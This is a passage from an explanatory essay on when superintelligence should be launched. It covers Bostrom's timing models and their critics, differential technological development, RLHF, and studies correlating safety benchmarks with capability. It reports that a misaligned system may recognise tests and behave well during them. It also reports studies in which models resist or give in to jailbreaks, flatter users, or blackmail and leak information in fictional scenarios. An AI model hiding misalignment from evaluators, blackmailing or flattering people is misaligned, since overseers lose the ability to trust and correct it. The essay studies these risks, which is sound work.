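| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

This table has 31.4 years where Bostrom's has 14.3, which is a misprint. A LessWrong commenter found the error by reprogramming the model, and the formula also gives 31.4.

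Both very fast and very slow safety progress lead to an early launch. If the risk halves every year, researchers do most of the useful work within four years, and people have little reason to wait longer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, it is already below the acceptable level of 69%. People should then launch at once, because waiting would add more to their risk of death than it would remove from the launch. With the same starting risk, they should not wait at all if the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year, and the longest wait is 9.6 years, when it falls by about 8% a year.

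If a successful launch made people immortal, m1 would be zero and the acceptable risk would be m0/(m0 + k). This is Binder's formula for humanity's survival, with a person's risk of death in place of humanity's risk of extinction. The person's risk is 2.5% a year, 25 times the 0.1% in the earlier example, which accounts for most of the difference between nine years and 38. Binder warned in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier launches than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Presumably, safer methods could persuade such people to launch when they would otherwise have held back.

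### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom next discounted future years of life at 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 further years count as about 33, while the 40 that people can expect anyway count as about 18. This lowers the break-even risk for a choice between launching now and never launching from 97% to 44%.

Discounting also lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of the long life after a launch relative to the years people already expect. If safety progress is very slow, with the risk starting at 80% and falling by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 612 years. In the model, only about 1,800 of today's eight billion people would still be alive by then, so choosing that wait would in practice mean choosing never to launch.

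Bostrom then assumed that life after the launch would be twice as good as life now. This favours an earlier launch, but only up to a point, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy the better life. With a starting risk of 50% falling by 10% a year, the best wait is 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good, and 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good. Even if life became infinitely good, the best wait would be about three and a half years.

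When the launch would improve people's lives, a higher discount rate can shorten the ideal delay instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the improvement soon. If life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the delay in this example from 7.7 years to 5.7.

Bostrom next adjusted for caution. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even though the average outcome is the same as not playing. Bostrom assumed that each extra year is worth less to someone who already expects many. He used the same kind of formula as Jones, with γ for the strength of the effect, but applied it to years of life instead of consumption. From studies in health economics he took a fairly mild γ of 0.26. Someone with that value would refuse the coin toss but accept a 60% chance of doubling their life against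 a 40% chance of immediate death, which many people would surely also refuse.

The table shows how the best wait changes with each adjustment when the risk starts at 50%. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Model | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
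| With life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| With diminishing value of extra years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The adjustments move the date by only a few years if safety work is going reasonably well, but if it is going slowly, whether people should launch now or wait for decades depends on them. Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

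### A pause once AGI exists

These models assume that people could launch today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's next model drops both assumptions by dividing the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before full deployment.

During Phase 1, safety researchers have only weaker systems and theory. At the start of Phase 2, they get what Bostrom called a "safety windfall", because they can probe the finished system, build in oversight and use the system to speed up their research. Progress slows after they solve the easier problems. In his illustration, launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of Phase 2 and 25% for the following year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

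The table shows the best pause length when safety progress is 5% a year in both Phase 1 and the five-year stretch of Phase 2. The calculations include the 3% discount rate, the better quality of life and the diminishing value of extra years.

| AGI becomes available | 20% risk if launched today | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 9 months | 1.3 years | 5.0 years |
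| In 10 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

Many of these pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because Bostrom assumed that progress slows down at those points. People should pause until the easy gains run out, so a different guess about when that happens would change the answer. The gains are also limited, since the first 1.3 years cut the risk only roughly in half. If AGI were available now with a 50% launch risk, people would pause for 1.3 years and then launch with a 26% risk.

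Bostrom also asked what people should do if they could shorten Phase 1. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk and AGI is ten years away. On the normal schedule, ten years of research, cutting the risk by 5% a year, would lower it to about 30%, and a 1.3-year pause would then lower it to about 16%. If people could have AGI immediately, the model favours skipping the ten years, pausing for 1.3 years and launching at a 26% risk. They would accept ten extra percentage points of extinction risk to avoid ten more years of ordinary deaths and reach the better life sooner.

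Bostrom summed up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A LessWrong reader compared it to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. The comparison is unkind, but the strategy does depend on someone recognising that AGI has arrived, having the power to hold it back and being willing to use that power. The model also assumes that the windfall is the same size however little researchers have prepared for it. If ten years of earlier work would have taught them what to look for in the finished system, skipping those years would do more harm than the model accounts for.

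The best length for the pause also depends on how ordinary mortality changes once AGI exists. Bostrom thought a sudden change would more likely raise mortality than lower it, since systems just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or provoke a war. If AGI were available now with a 20% launch risk, a doubling of the yearly risk of death to 5% would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months. If medicine instead cut mortality to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause at a 50% launch risk would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate of 1.5%.

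### Testing before the launch

In the models so far, the people choosing the launch date know how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's last model, they don't. When AGI becomes available, they consider seven values for the launch risk, from 1% to 99%, to be equally likely. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that the system fails a test equals its risk, so a system with a 40% risk fails 40% of the time.

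If AGI were available now, the first test would come after about ten weeks. By then the average risk across the seven possibilities would have fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass would lower it to about 24%, and a failure would raise it to about 64%. The tests separate terrible systems from tolerable ones but are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

Instead of fixing a launch date in advance, people in this model launch early if the system keeps passing tests and hold it back if it keeps failing. With AGI available now and progress of 5% a year after the windfall, the average pause is 1.4 years for a system that started at a 1% risk and 8.9 years for one that started at 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait before launch from 3.9 years to just over five and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress after the windfall is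 10% a year, testing brings the average launch forward by two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing increases expected wellbeing in both cases, but by less than 4%, which Bostrom attributed partly to his assumption that the tests were infrequent and insensitive.

The larger difficulty is that Bostrom assumes the systems don't deceive the tests. Häggström warned in his critique of Bostrom that a misaligned superintelligence may well hide its misalignment. If dangerous systems can recognise a test and behave well during it, they will pass about as often as safe ones, and a run of passes could lead people to launch early for no good reason. Bostrom did note that the value of testing depends on the quality of the tests and on whether those in charge are willing to act on the results.

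### Old and young, rich and poor

How long a person should want to wait depends on their life expectancy. Bostrom's tables use a single average, but his formula gives a separate answer for each life expectancy. In the table, launch risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and people value only the length of their lives.

| Years a person can expect to live without superintelligence | Acceptable launch risk | Best wait |
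|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | None |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 20 | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

Even these figures understate the disagreement, because the formula assumes that a person's risk of death is the same every year. A healthy twenty-year-old may have 60 years left, but almost none of her risk of death falls in the next decade. Her yearly risk is about 0.07%, the same as Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so m0 equals m1 and the acceptable launch risk is zero. She has no reason to want a launch this year if it will be safer next year. In rich countries, the yearly risk of death reaches about 0.4% at around fifty, when the formula gives an acceptable launch risk of 3%. Safety progress of 10% a year would take about 27 years to bring a 50% launch risk down to that level, so she should want to wait about that long.

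The same problem affects the average. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's people each year, less than a third of the 2.5% in his models. At a constant 0.8%, the best wait in the main example would be about twenty years instead of nine. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older, so the best wait is somewhere between the two. That still favours a launch within a couple of decades, but Bostrom's tables overstate the harm of waiting in the early years.

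Poverty and illness also matter. People whose lives are going badly have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom therefore argued that prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should want an earlier launch than people who weigh everyone equally. He also found that people in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, even though poor countries have younger populations, which might otherwise lead the poor to prefer waiting. The gap in remaining years is much narrower than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years.

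A prioritarian also has to decide whether old people are badly off because they have little time left or well off because they have already had long lives. Bostrom rejected the second view with an example. Two people aged 10 and 20 have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one live to 50. He found it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the medicine just for having lived fewer years so far.

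Bostrom gave more attention to the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On this view the old have little to gain from a launch and the young could lose the normal lifespan they expect, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom thought people find this view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove. He also cited a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that many very old people value staying alive, but not that they would want another thousand years.

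Family ties may not settle the conflict either. An old woman might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for her sake, and Bostrom guessed that the two effects roughly cancel out. He also thought delay could become permanent if those in charge are always healthy and middle-aged. They may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then new people with the same preference will have replaced them.

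### Long lives for whom?

Some LessWrong readers thought the results depended on the figure of 1,400 years. One complained that Bostrom could just as well have chosen a billion, which would make an immediate launch best in almost every case. Bostrom admitted that his choice was somewhat arbitrary, but replied that a billion years would not have this effect in his fuller models. In the simple timing model, using a billion shortens the 9.4-year wait by only about three months, because the result depends mainly on the chance of living to see a successful launch.

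The best wait changes more if life after the launch is much shorter. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the best wait would be more than 19 years.

Another reader asked why we should assume everyone would get the treatments, when perhaps only billionaires would. Suppose a tenth of people live for 1,400 years and the rest gain nothing. The break-even risk for launching now or never falls to 77%, and the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 11.5. The change is small only because the tenth who benefit gain so much that they dominate the average. The other nine-tenths would be risking their lives so that others could live longer, and they should oppose the launch at any level of risk unless it improved their lives in some other way. Bostrom largely left the question of who benefits out of his paper, but the claim that the poor should want an early launch depends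 on the answer.

Bostrom's models count a failed launch as death, but the commenter cousin_it raised a worse possibility, that a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If one failure in ten left people alive for 1,400 years in a state as bad as ordinary life is good, the wait in the main example would lengthen by about a year. It would lengthen further if such failures were more common or worse, and nobody knows how likely they are.

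### People who do not exist yet

The most common objection on LessWrong was that Bostrom had left out future generations. The commenter habryka called it "deeply sociopathic" to base public decisions on indifference to them. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

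Bostrom was more modest in his replies than in his paper. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He compared it to one group in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories each get some votes, and thought it useful to work out what each group would want. He had done the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally.

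Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. Another commenter doubted that the concern is strong, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people, asked plainly, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad.

People who put their own interests well ahead of future generations' can still want a much later launch than Bostrom's tables suggest. The commenter who found the misprint recalculated Bostrom's simple timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% launch risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and their life expectancy was still more than a thousand years. Every launch in the table came at least four years later. In the main example, where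 the risk starts at 50%, the same sacrifice lengthened the wait from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and cut the launch risk from 19% to about 6%.

The same commenter drew a disturbing comparison from one of Bostrom's footnotes, in which Bostrom allows the launch risk to stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill. Under the first model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject the certain killing as monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should think the gamble is worse, because the certain killing leaves survivors who can have children.

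Bostrom replied that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. He also noted that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand. These distinctions are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that his models leave out. This supports the commenter's point that we cannot decide which risks to accept from life expectancy alone.

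### What living people want

Even setting future generations aside, people alive now want things besides long and pleasant lives. Jan Kulveit, who raised the first objection on LessWrong, mentioned that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. He thought Bostrom's surgery analogy left out the patient's own wishes and let a utilitarian planner schedule the operation. Bostrom answered that the patient still decides and that the analysis is meant to inform the choice. He agreed that a wish for the world to continue matters, but thought it belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had put off.

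If people alive today want humanity to continue, disappointing them harms them, and that harm already counts on a person-affecting view that gives weight to people's wishes. Bostrom's results follow from a narrower person-affecting view, in which only the length and quality of life matter.

Häggström made a similar complaint more angrily. He thought few ordinary people would say they would accept a 20% or even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, though he cited no survey. Bostrom had anticipated part of this in a footnote, saying that people may misjudge their own interests or adjust their answers to fit social norms. Häggström called it paternalism to override people's stated wishes on such grounds when doing so might mean a 95% chance that everyone dies. He also objected that Bostrom does not address whether people would consent, which is a separate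 question from whether they would benefit.

A 95% risk favors launching immediately in only one of Bostrom's results, which assumes that safety work achieves nothing and that people do not discount the future. With a 3% discount rate and no safety progress, people facing that risk should never launch.

Both critics expected readers to ignore such conditions. Kulveit predicted that people would cite the paper as a general argument for acceleration and retreat to its narrow assumptions when challenged. Häggström said Bostrom had given himself a "deniability clause" by setting the impersonal view aside, and held him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first. Bostrom granted that misuse was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message. He states in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways in which a badly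 run pause could backfire. But he also wrote, without qualification, that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence. On his own website he called it "clear" that people will live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but on LessWrong he called this only "plausible". His wording is therefore partly responsible if readers draw a stronger conclusion than the models support.

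### Long life by other means

Bostrom's case for hurrying assumes that people alive today will probably die at the usual ages unless superintelligence saves them. He also considered what would happen if ordinary medicine saved them first. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might reasonably delay the launch for 50 years, because this would add less risk of dying than waiting ten years at present mortality. But his main results do not include the probability of such a breakthrough, and several readers asked why he had not estimated it.

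Even a 10% chance that people now alive will live 1,400 years without superintelligence would raise their life expectancy from 40 years to 176 and lower the break-even risk for launching now or never from 97% to 87%. A 50% chance would lower the break-even risk to 49%.

Other readers brought up cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The commenter quetzal_rainbow pointed out that Bostrom's argument for gambling on a small chance of survival works at least as well for cryonics, which endangers nobody else. Bostrom agreed that the technology may have been good enough for decades, but noted that hardly anyone uses it. He was more hopeful about anti-ageing medicine, where progress has been slow but AI short of superintelligence might, he thought, speed it up. He took this as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible, so that medical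 researchers would have the most useful AI during it.

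## Should safety research be kept ahead of capability research?

Binder and Bostrom took the speed of safety work as given and calculated how long to wait, but people could also try to change that speed. In the earlier examples, if launch risk halved every year instead of falling by 10%, the gap between the best launch date for humanity's survival and the best one for people alive today would shrink from nearly thirty years to less than five. Faster safety work would therefore remove much of the conflict between the interests of present and future people.

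### From technologies to ideas

Bostrom proposed changing the order of discoveries in *Existential Risks* (2002), mainly because he doubted that bans would work. He argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably cannot be stopped, since many independent powers could develop it and nobody can watch them all. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal for a ban on self-replicating nanobots. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps which comes first, so Bostrom called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors early and biological weapons as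 late as possible.

Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help with many other dangers. Someone who fears AI more than nanotechnology can accept the same principle but want AI slowed down. Muehlhauser and Salamon avoided this dispute in 2012 by applying the principle within AI. Their "differential intellectual progress" covers scientific and philosophical ideas as well as technologies.

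Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues brought the idea to scholars of responsible innovation, who had mostly studied one technology at a time, in *Differential technology development* (2022). They used climate change as a precedent, because low-emission technologies reduce the harm from older ones. They wanted governments and funders to favour defensive technologies, safety technologies and lower-risk substitutes. For AI, these might be software that finds security holes before attackers do, methods for controlling a model's goals, and narrow systems that do a job without general intelligence. In their post introducing the paper, they also saw merit in counting methods and institutions as technologies, which would bring their principle close to Muehlhauser and Salamon's.

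The principle is useful only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues thought both were sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology had spread widely. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), a related journal article, retains both conditions.

### Order and pace

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is 20 years away and safety researchers need 25 years to make it safe. A government could delay AGI by five years, or it could pay for enough extra research to speed up safety work by 25%, so that both would be ready in 20 years. The second policy changes the order of discoveries without delaying AGI. In reality, safety work has no finishing date, because the risk of launching AGI falls gradually. Keeping safety ahead means getting that risk down to an acceptable level by the time AGI is ready.

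This suggests a rough test for any piece of research, which is how far it brings safety forward compared with AGI. A discovery that brings safety forward by three years and AGI by one gains two years for safety relative to AGI. If those numbers are reversed, safety loses two years, even though the discovery helped safety researchers.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought governments could apply the principle through funding or through review boards that restrict some research and encourage other research. They objected, however, that we often do not know which progress to speed up. For example, better communication networks could make AGI more dangerous by giving it more machines to reach. But if the world will be thoroughly networked anyway, further work might make the networks more resilient to attack.

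Calculation may not settle such cases. *Differential technological development: some early thinking* reports a simple model, based on survey results, in which speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce the total risk of the most extreme catastrophes. The result depended heavily on a few numbers that are very hard to estimate, and different guesses would have reversed it.

The objection has less force against AI safety research itself. Someone who studies how to detect deception in a model is at least working directly on safety. A chip designer or a neuroscientist affects both dates indirectly, and people have disagreed for years about whether such work helps.

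### Faster computer hardware

Faster chips bring AGI closer, and Bostrom thought they also make it more dangerous. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he argued that developers with plenty of computing power can rely on brute force and need less understanding of what they are building.

Bostrom also worried about hardware overhang, a stock of cheap computing power that lets AI capability jump once researchers discover the right software. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, then after a ten-year delay in discovering how to build AGI, a budget that would have run one copy will run 32. People would have less time to respond to such a jump, and they would find it harder to limit how much hardware the AI could reach. Small projects could also compete with large ones, and Bostrom expected small projects to be less careful. He thought a sudden jump might have one advantage,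 because it makes it more likely that a single power ends up in charge and can prevent further conflict, though many people would consider that another danger.

Hardware has also helped safety research by making the internet possible, since much of the field came together online. Bostrom replied that existing computers were probably good enough for such purposes. Kenzi Amodei was unconvinced, because people in the 1800s could have said the same about their machines and been wrong.

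The overhang Bostrom described requires chips to pile up while the software is missing, but developers have mostly used more computing power to build more capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) ranked language models by general capability and by the computing power used to train them, and the two rankings nearly matched. For models not yet trained as assistants, the rank correlation was about 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. This makes a huge jump from idle hardware less likely, though a developer can still use the chips that trained a model to run many copies of it. An overhang could also build up during a pause if chipmakers kept working while AI developers stopped.

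### Brain emulation before AI

In 2002, Bostrom preferred that superintelligence be developed before nanotechnology, with one main exception. If it was important to reach superintelligence through whole brain emulation, which means uploading a mind by imitating a particular brain in detail, people might want nanotechnology first because it would make uploading much easier.

By 2014 he had examined three reasons for preferring emulations to AI and had doubts about all of them:

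- We understand how human minds perform, so emulations might surprise us less. But people would modify them, and nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave. Engineers could also design an AI to be easy to understand.
- Emulations would inherit human values. But an emulation might be accurate enough to do a job without being accurate enough to keep its owner's values, and humans are often not very nice anyway.
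- Emulations might bring a slower takeoff, with more time to keep control. But a slow takeoff also makes several competing powers more likely, and Bostrom was not sure it would be slower.

He also feared that neuroscientists would learn enough from brain emulation research to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain's design without copying a particular mind. He thought this would probably be bad. Funding brain emulation for the sake of safety could therefore lead to a dangerous kind of AI sooner.

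Even if emulations came first, somebody would probably build AI later, so humanity would go through two dangerous transitions. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk. Having emulations first improves humanity's chances only if it cuts the later risk from AI to below about 11%. It might, because fast and numerous emulations would be closer to the AI in ability and could control it more easily. Bostrom judged that emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but he could not tell whether it helps overall.

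Researchers may not be able to choose whether brain emulation arrives before other forms of AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's analogy that it is far easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. They reply that someone who knows nothing about architecture may do better to copy a sturdy house than to design one. So far, Yudkowsky's analogy has held up better, since developers have built general-purpose AI without emulating a human brain. Bostrom thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger if the two technologies were likely to arrive at about the same time, which now looks doubtful.

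### Building AGI early

In a 2012 paper, Joel Pitt and Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who was trying to build AGI, argued for pressing ahead while tools and hardware are still primitive. Their argument, which Sotala and Yampolskiy recorded, reverses the overhang argument. If chips are going to improve anyway, finding the software early leaves less spare computing power for an AGI to use.

Yudkowsky wanted a safe design first. He argued that safety research might show that whole classes of design are fundamentally unsafe, and that it would be better to learn this before companies had invested heavily in them.

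Goertzel's plan brings AGI sooner, so it helps safety only if researchers learn enough from a weak AGI to solve safety problems sooner by an even larger margin. Researchers have learned things from working models that would have been hard to establish by theory. For instance, Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred.

But AI developers' tools are no longer primitive. Because chips improve every year, the hardware half of Goertzel's argument would, on its own, always favour building AGI immediately. His argument also depends on the first AGI being weak enough for people to learn safely from its mistakes, which becomes harder to believe as hardware and models improve.

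### A safety method that sold chatbots

Research aimed directly at safety can speed up capability as well. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works in three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one.
2. Engineers train a second model to predict these choices.
3. They adjust the first model so that it gives answers the second model scores highly.

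The method appealed to safety researchers because people can often recognise a good answer even though nobody can write down a formula for one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also makes models easier to sell. People prefer competent answers, so a developer who trains a model on their preferences is partly training it to be competent. *A genealogy of AI safety* gives a rough count of 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the increase to RLHF changing from a safety topic into standard practice.

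This history does not show whether RLHF put safety research further ahead of capability research or further behind it. Without RLHF, companies might have sold models that were harder to direct. But useful chatbots attract customers and investment, which pay for more capable models. If RLHF brought safety and capability advances forward equally, it left their order unchanged and gave safety researchers less time for their other work.

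A funder could limit the spillover by favouring safety work that has little commercial use, but companies would then have less reason to adopt the results. Some of the most useful safety methods may be popular with developers because they also improve the product.

### Do more capable models score as safer?

Safety research would not need to stay ahead of capability research if models became safer simply by becoming more capable. Ren and colleagues tested part of this idea by comparing models' safety benchmark scores with their general capability.

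The researchers used the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to calculate one capability score for each model. The score was the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, and it captured about 71% of the variation between them. The researchers then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on various safety tests as they did on capability. In the table, 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

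| Safety test | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations better | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Repeats fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers closer to what people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins more users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups more equally | 0.33 |
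| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists more attempts to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Repeats back the user's preferred answer less often | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knows less that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the tests of general capability had an average correlation of about 0.68. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report higher scores on these benchmarks and call it progress in safety. Ren and colleagues named this "safetywashing". They also tentatively suggested that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves may not.

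A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capabilities. If the test is good, the property will probably improve as models do, so Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist in more capable models. A low correlation also doesn't rule out spillovers from safety research to capabilities, because the study measured whether more capable models get better safety scores, not whether safety methods make models more capable. The models it covered, such as Llama-3 70B, are also far less capable than those of 2026.

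More recent studies have found little sign that greater capability makes models behave more safely. In tests of biological hazards, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. A model's knowledge of dangerous biology seemed unrelated to how often it refused harmful requests.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to act dangerously as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most inclined to act dangerously. The paper measured capability by Chatbot Arena rating, which Ren and colleagues had examined a year earlier as a measure of alignment. Researchers agree so little about what the rating measures that it is hard to say whether a method that raises it is safety research or capability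 research.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models with more academic knowledge did better at customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But they were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour. Knowledge was almost unrelated to resisting jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the group to about 40 models, the correlation with good behaviour shrank to −0.16 and the one with resisting jailbreaks rose to 0.34. These changes could be due to chance, but they suggest that twenty models are too few to support a theory.

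Models from different developers varied considerably in safety even when they had similar knowledge, and among models from the same developer, knowledge and safety had little consistent relation. This suggests that developers' choices matter, though Wang and colleagues warned against treating the pattern as causal.

A safety score can easily mislead. In the R-Judge benchmark, models read records of AI agents at work and judge whether the agents behaved safely. A program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models on the benchmark's main score. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives a model credit for failing at a harmful task even if it tried, so an incompetent model can look safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, got the highest AgentHarm score in the main comparison.

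The newest results are similar. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual lives, scores capability and avoiding harm separately. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm.

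Together, these studies support funding safety research separately, because developers cannot assume that a more capable model will behave safely. They do not establish whether researchers can do that work without also making models more capable.

### How much research is about safety?

Estimates of the share of AI research devoted to safety range from about 2% to more than 12%, largely because researchers count different things. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific research, wrote its own definition because *How we define AI safety tools* found no widely accepted standard for what belongs in the field.

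| Estimate | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research worldwide, 2017–2022 | A broad field, including fairness and explainability | About 2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 papers on generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability | 12.5% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Two leading machine-learning conferences, 2026 | Misalignment and risks from advanced AI | 8.3% |

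The lowest figure, from ETO's *The state of global AI research*, is also the oldest, and it covers all AI research, much of which has nothing to do with building general-purpose systems. ETO estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* that researchers published about 30,000 safety articles over those years, with gender bias and data poisoning among the main topics. Someone concerned about extinction would not count many of these as safety research. After adding data for 2023, ETO found fast growth but still described safety work, in the title of its update, as "a drop in the bucket". ETO's *AI safety* page shows that output rose 365% in China between 2019 and 2024 and 66% in the United States, which still published more.

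*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only generative AI, which produces text or images, and counts reliability research along with safety research. Customers want reliability anyway, so the share it reports probably includes a good deal of work that companies would do even if they had no concern about catastrophe.

The most recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), covers 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, with fairness, truthfulness and reliability in separate categories from safety. It classified 4.2% of the papers as safety research. Nearly a fifth of these were about alignment training, a field close to RLHF and likely to have commercial uses. Without them, the share would be 3.4%.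 Only nine papers were about control, preventing harm from an AI that people cannot trust.

Conference papers leave out much of what safety researchers write, including reports, blog posts and unpublished drafts, and they reveal little about AI companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compared publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, using a language model to classify them from their titles. The safety share seemed to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, but the comparison missed many posts on a separate Anthropic website. A more basic problem, which one commenter pointed out, is that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Safety work therefore makes up a larger share of what they publish than of what they do.

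None of these counts measures money, staff or computing power. A company could publish dozens of safety papers while using nearly all its computing power to build stronger models. The labels can also be abused. Ren and colleagues noted that companies want to look responsible and researchers want grants, so both have a reason to describe capability work as safety work.

Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers accepted each year at the three conferences rose from nine to 999, while the total number of accepted papers rose only about fourfold. The 2026 figures do not yet include NeurIPS. By this measure, safety research has grown much faster than the rest of the field, as Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted, but it started from so few papers that it still made up only about one in twelve of those accepted in 2026.

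## When should safety work be done if nobody knows when AGI will arrive?

The case for keeping safety research ahead of capability research depends on researchers being able to do useful safety work before AGI exists. Many scientists in the early debate doubted this. Some thought AGI was too remote to worry about, others that nobody could work on its safety yet, and others that researchers would target their work better if they waited.

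The most common reason given for not working on AGI safety now was that AGI was far off. Sotala and Yampolskiy list the computer scientists Gordon Bell and Gordon Moore and the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker among those who thought so. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on unlikely futures. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called AGI risk an "imprudent pastime" because it distracts people from nearer threats. The American judge Richard Posner thought dedicated efforts could wait, but that people should gather information in the meantime.

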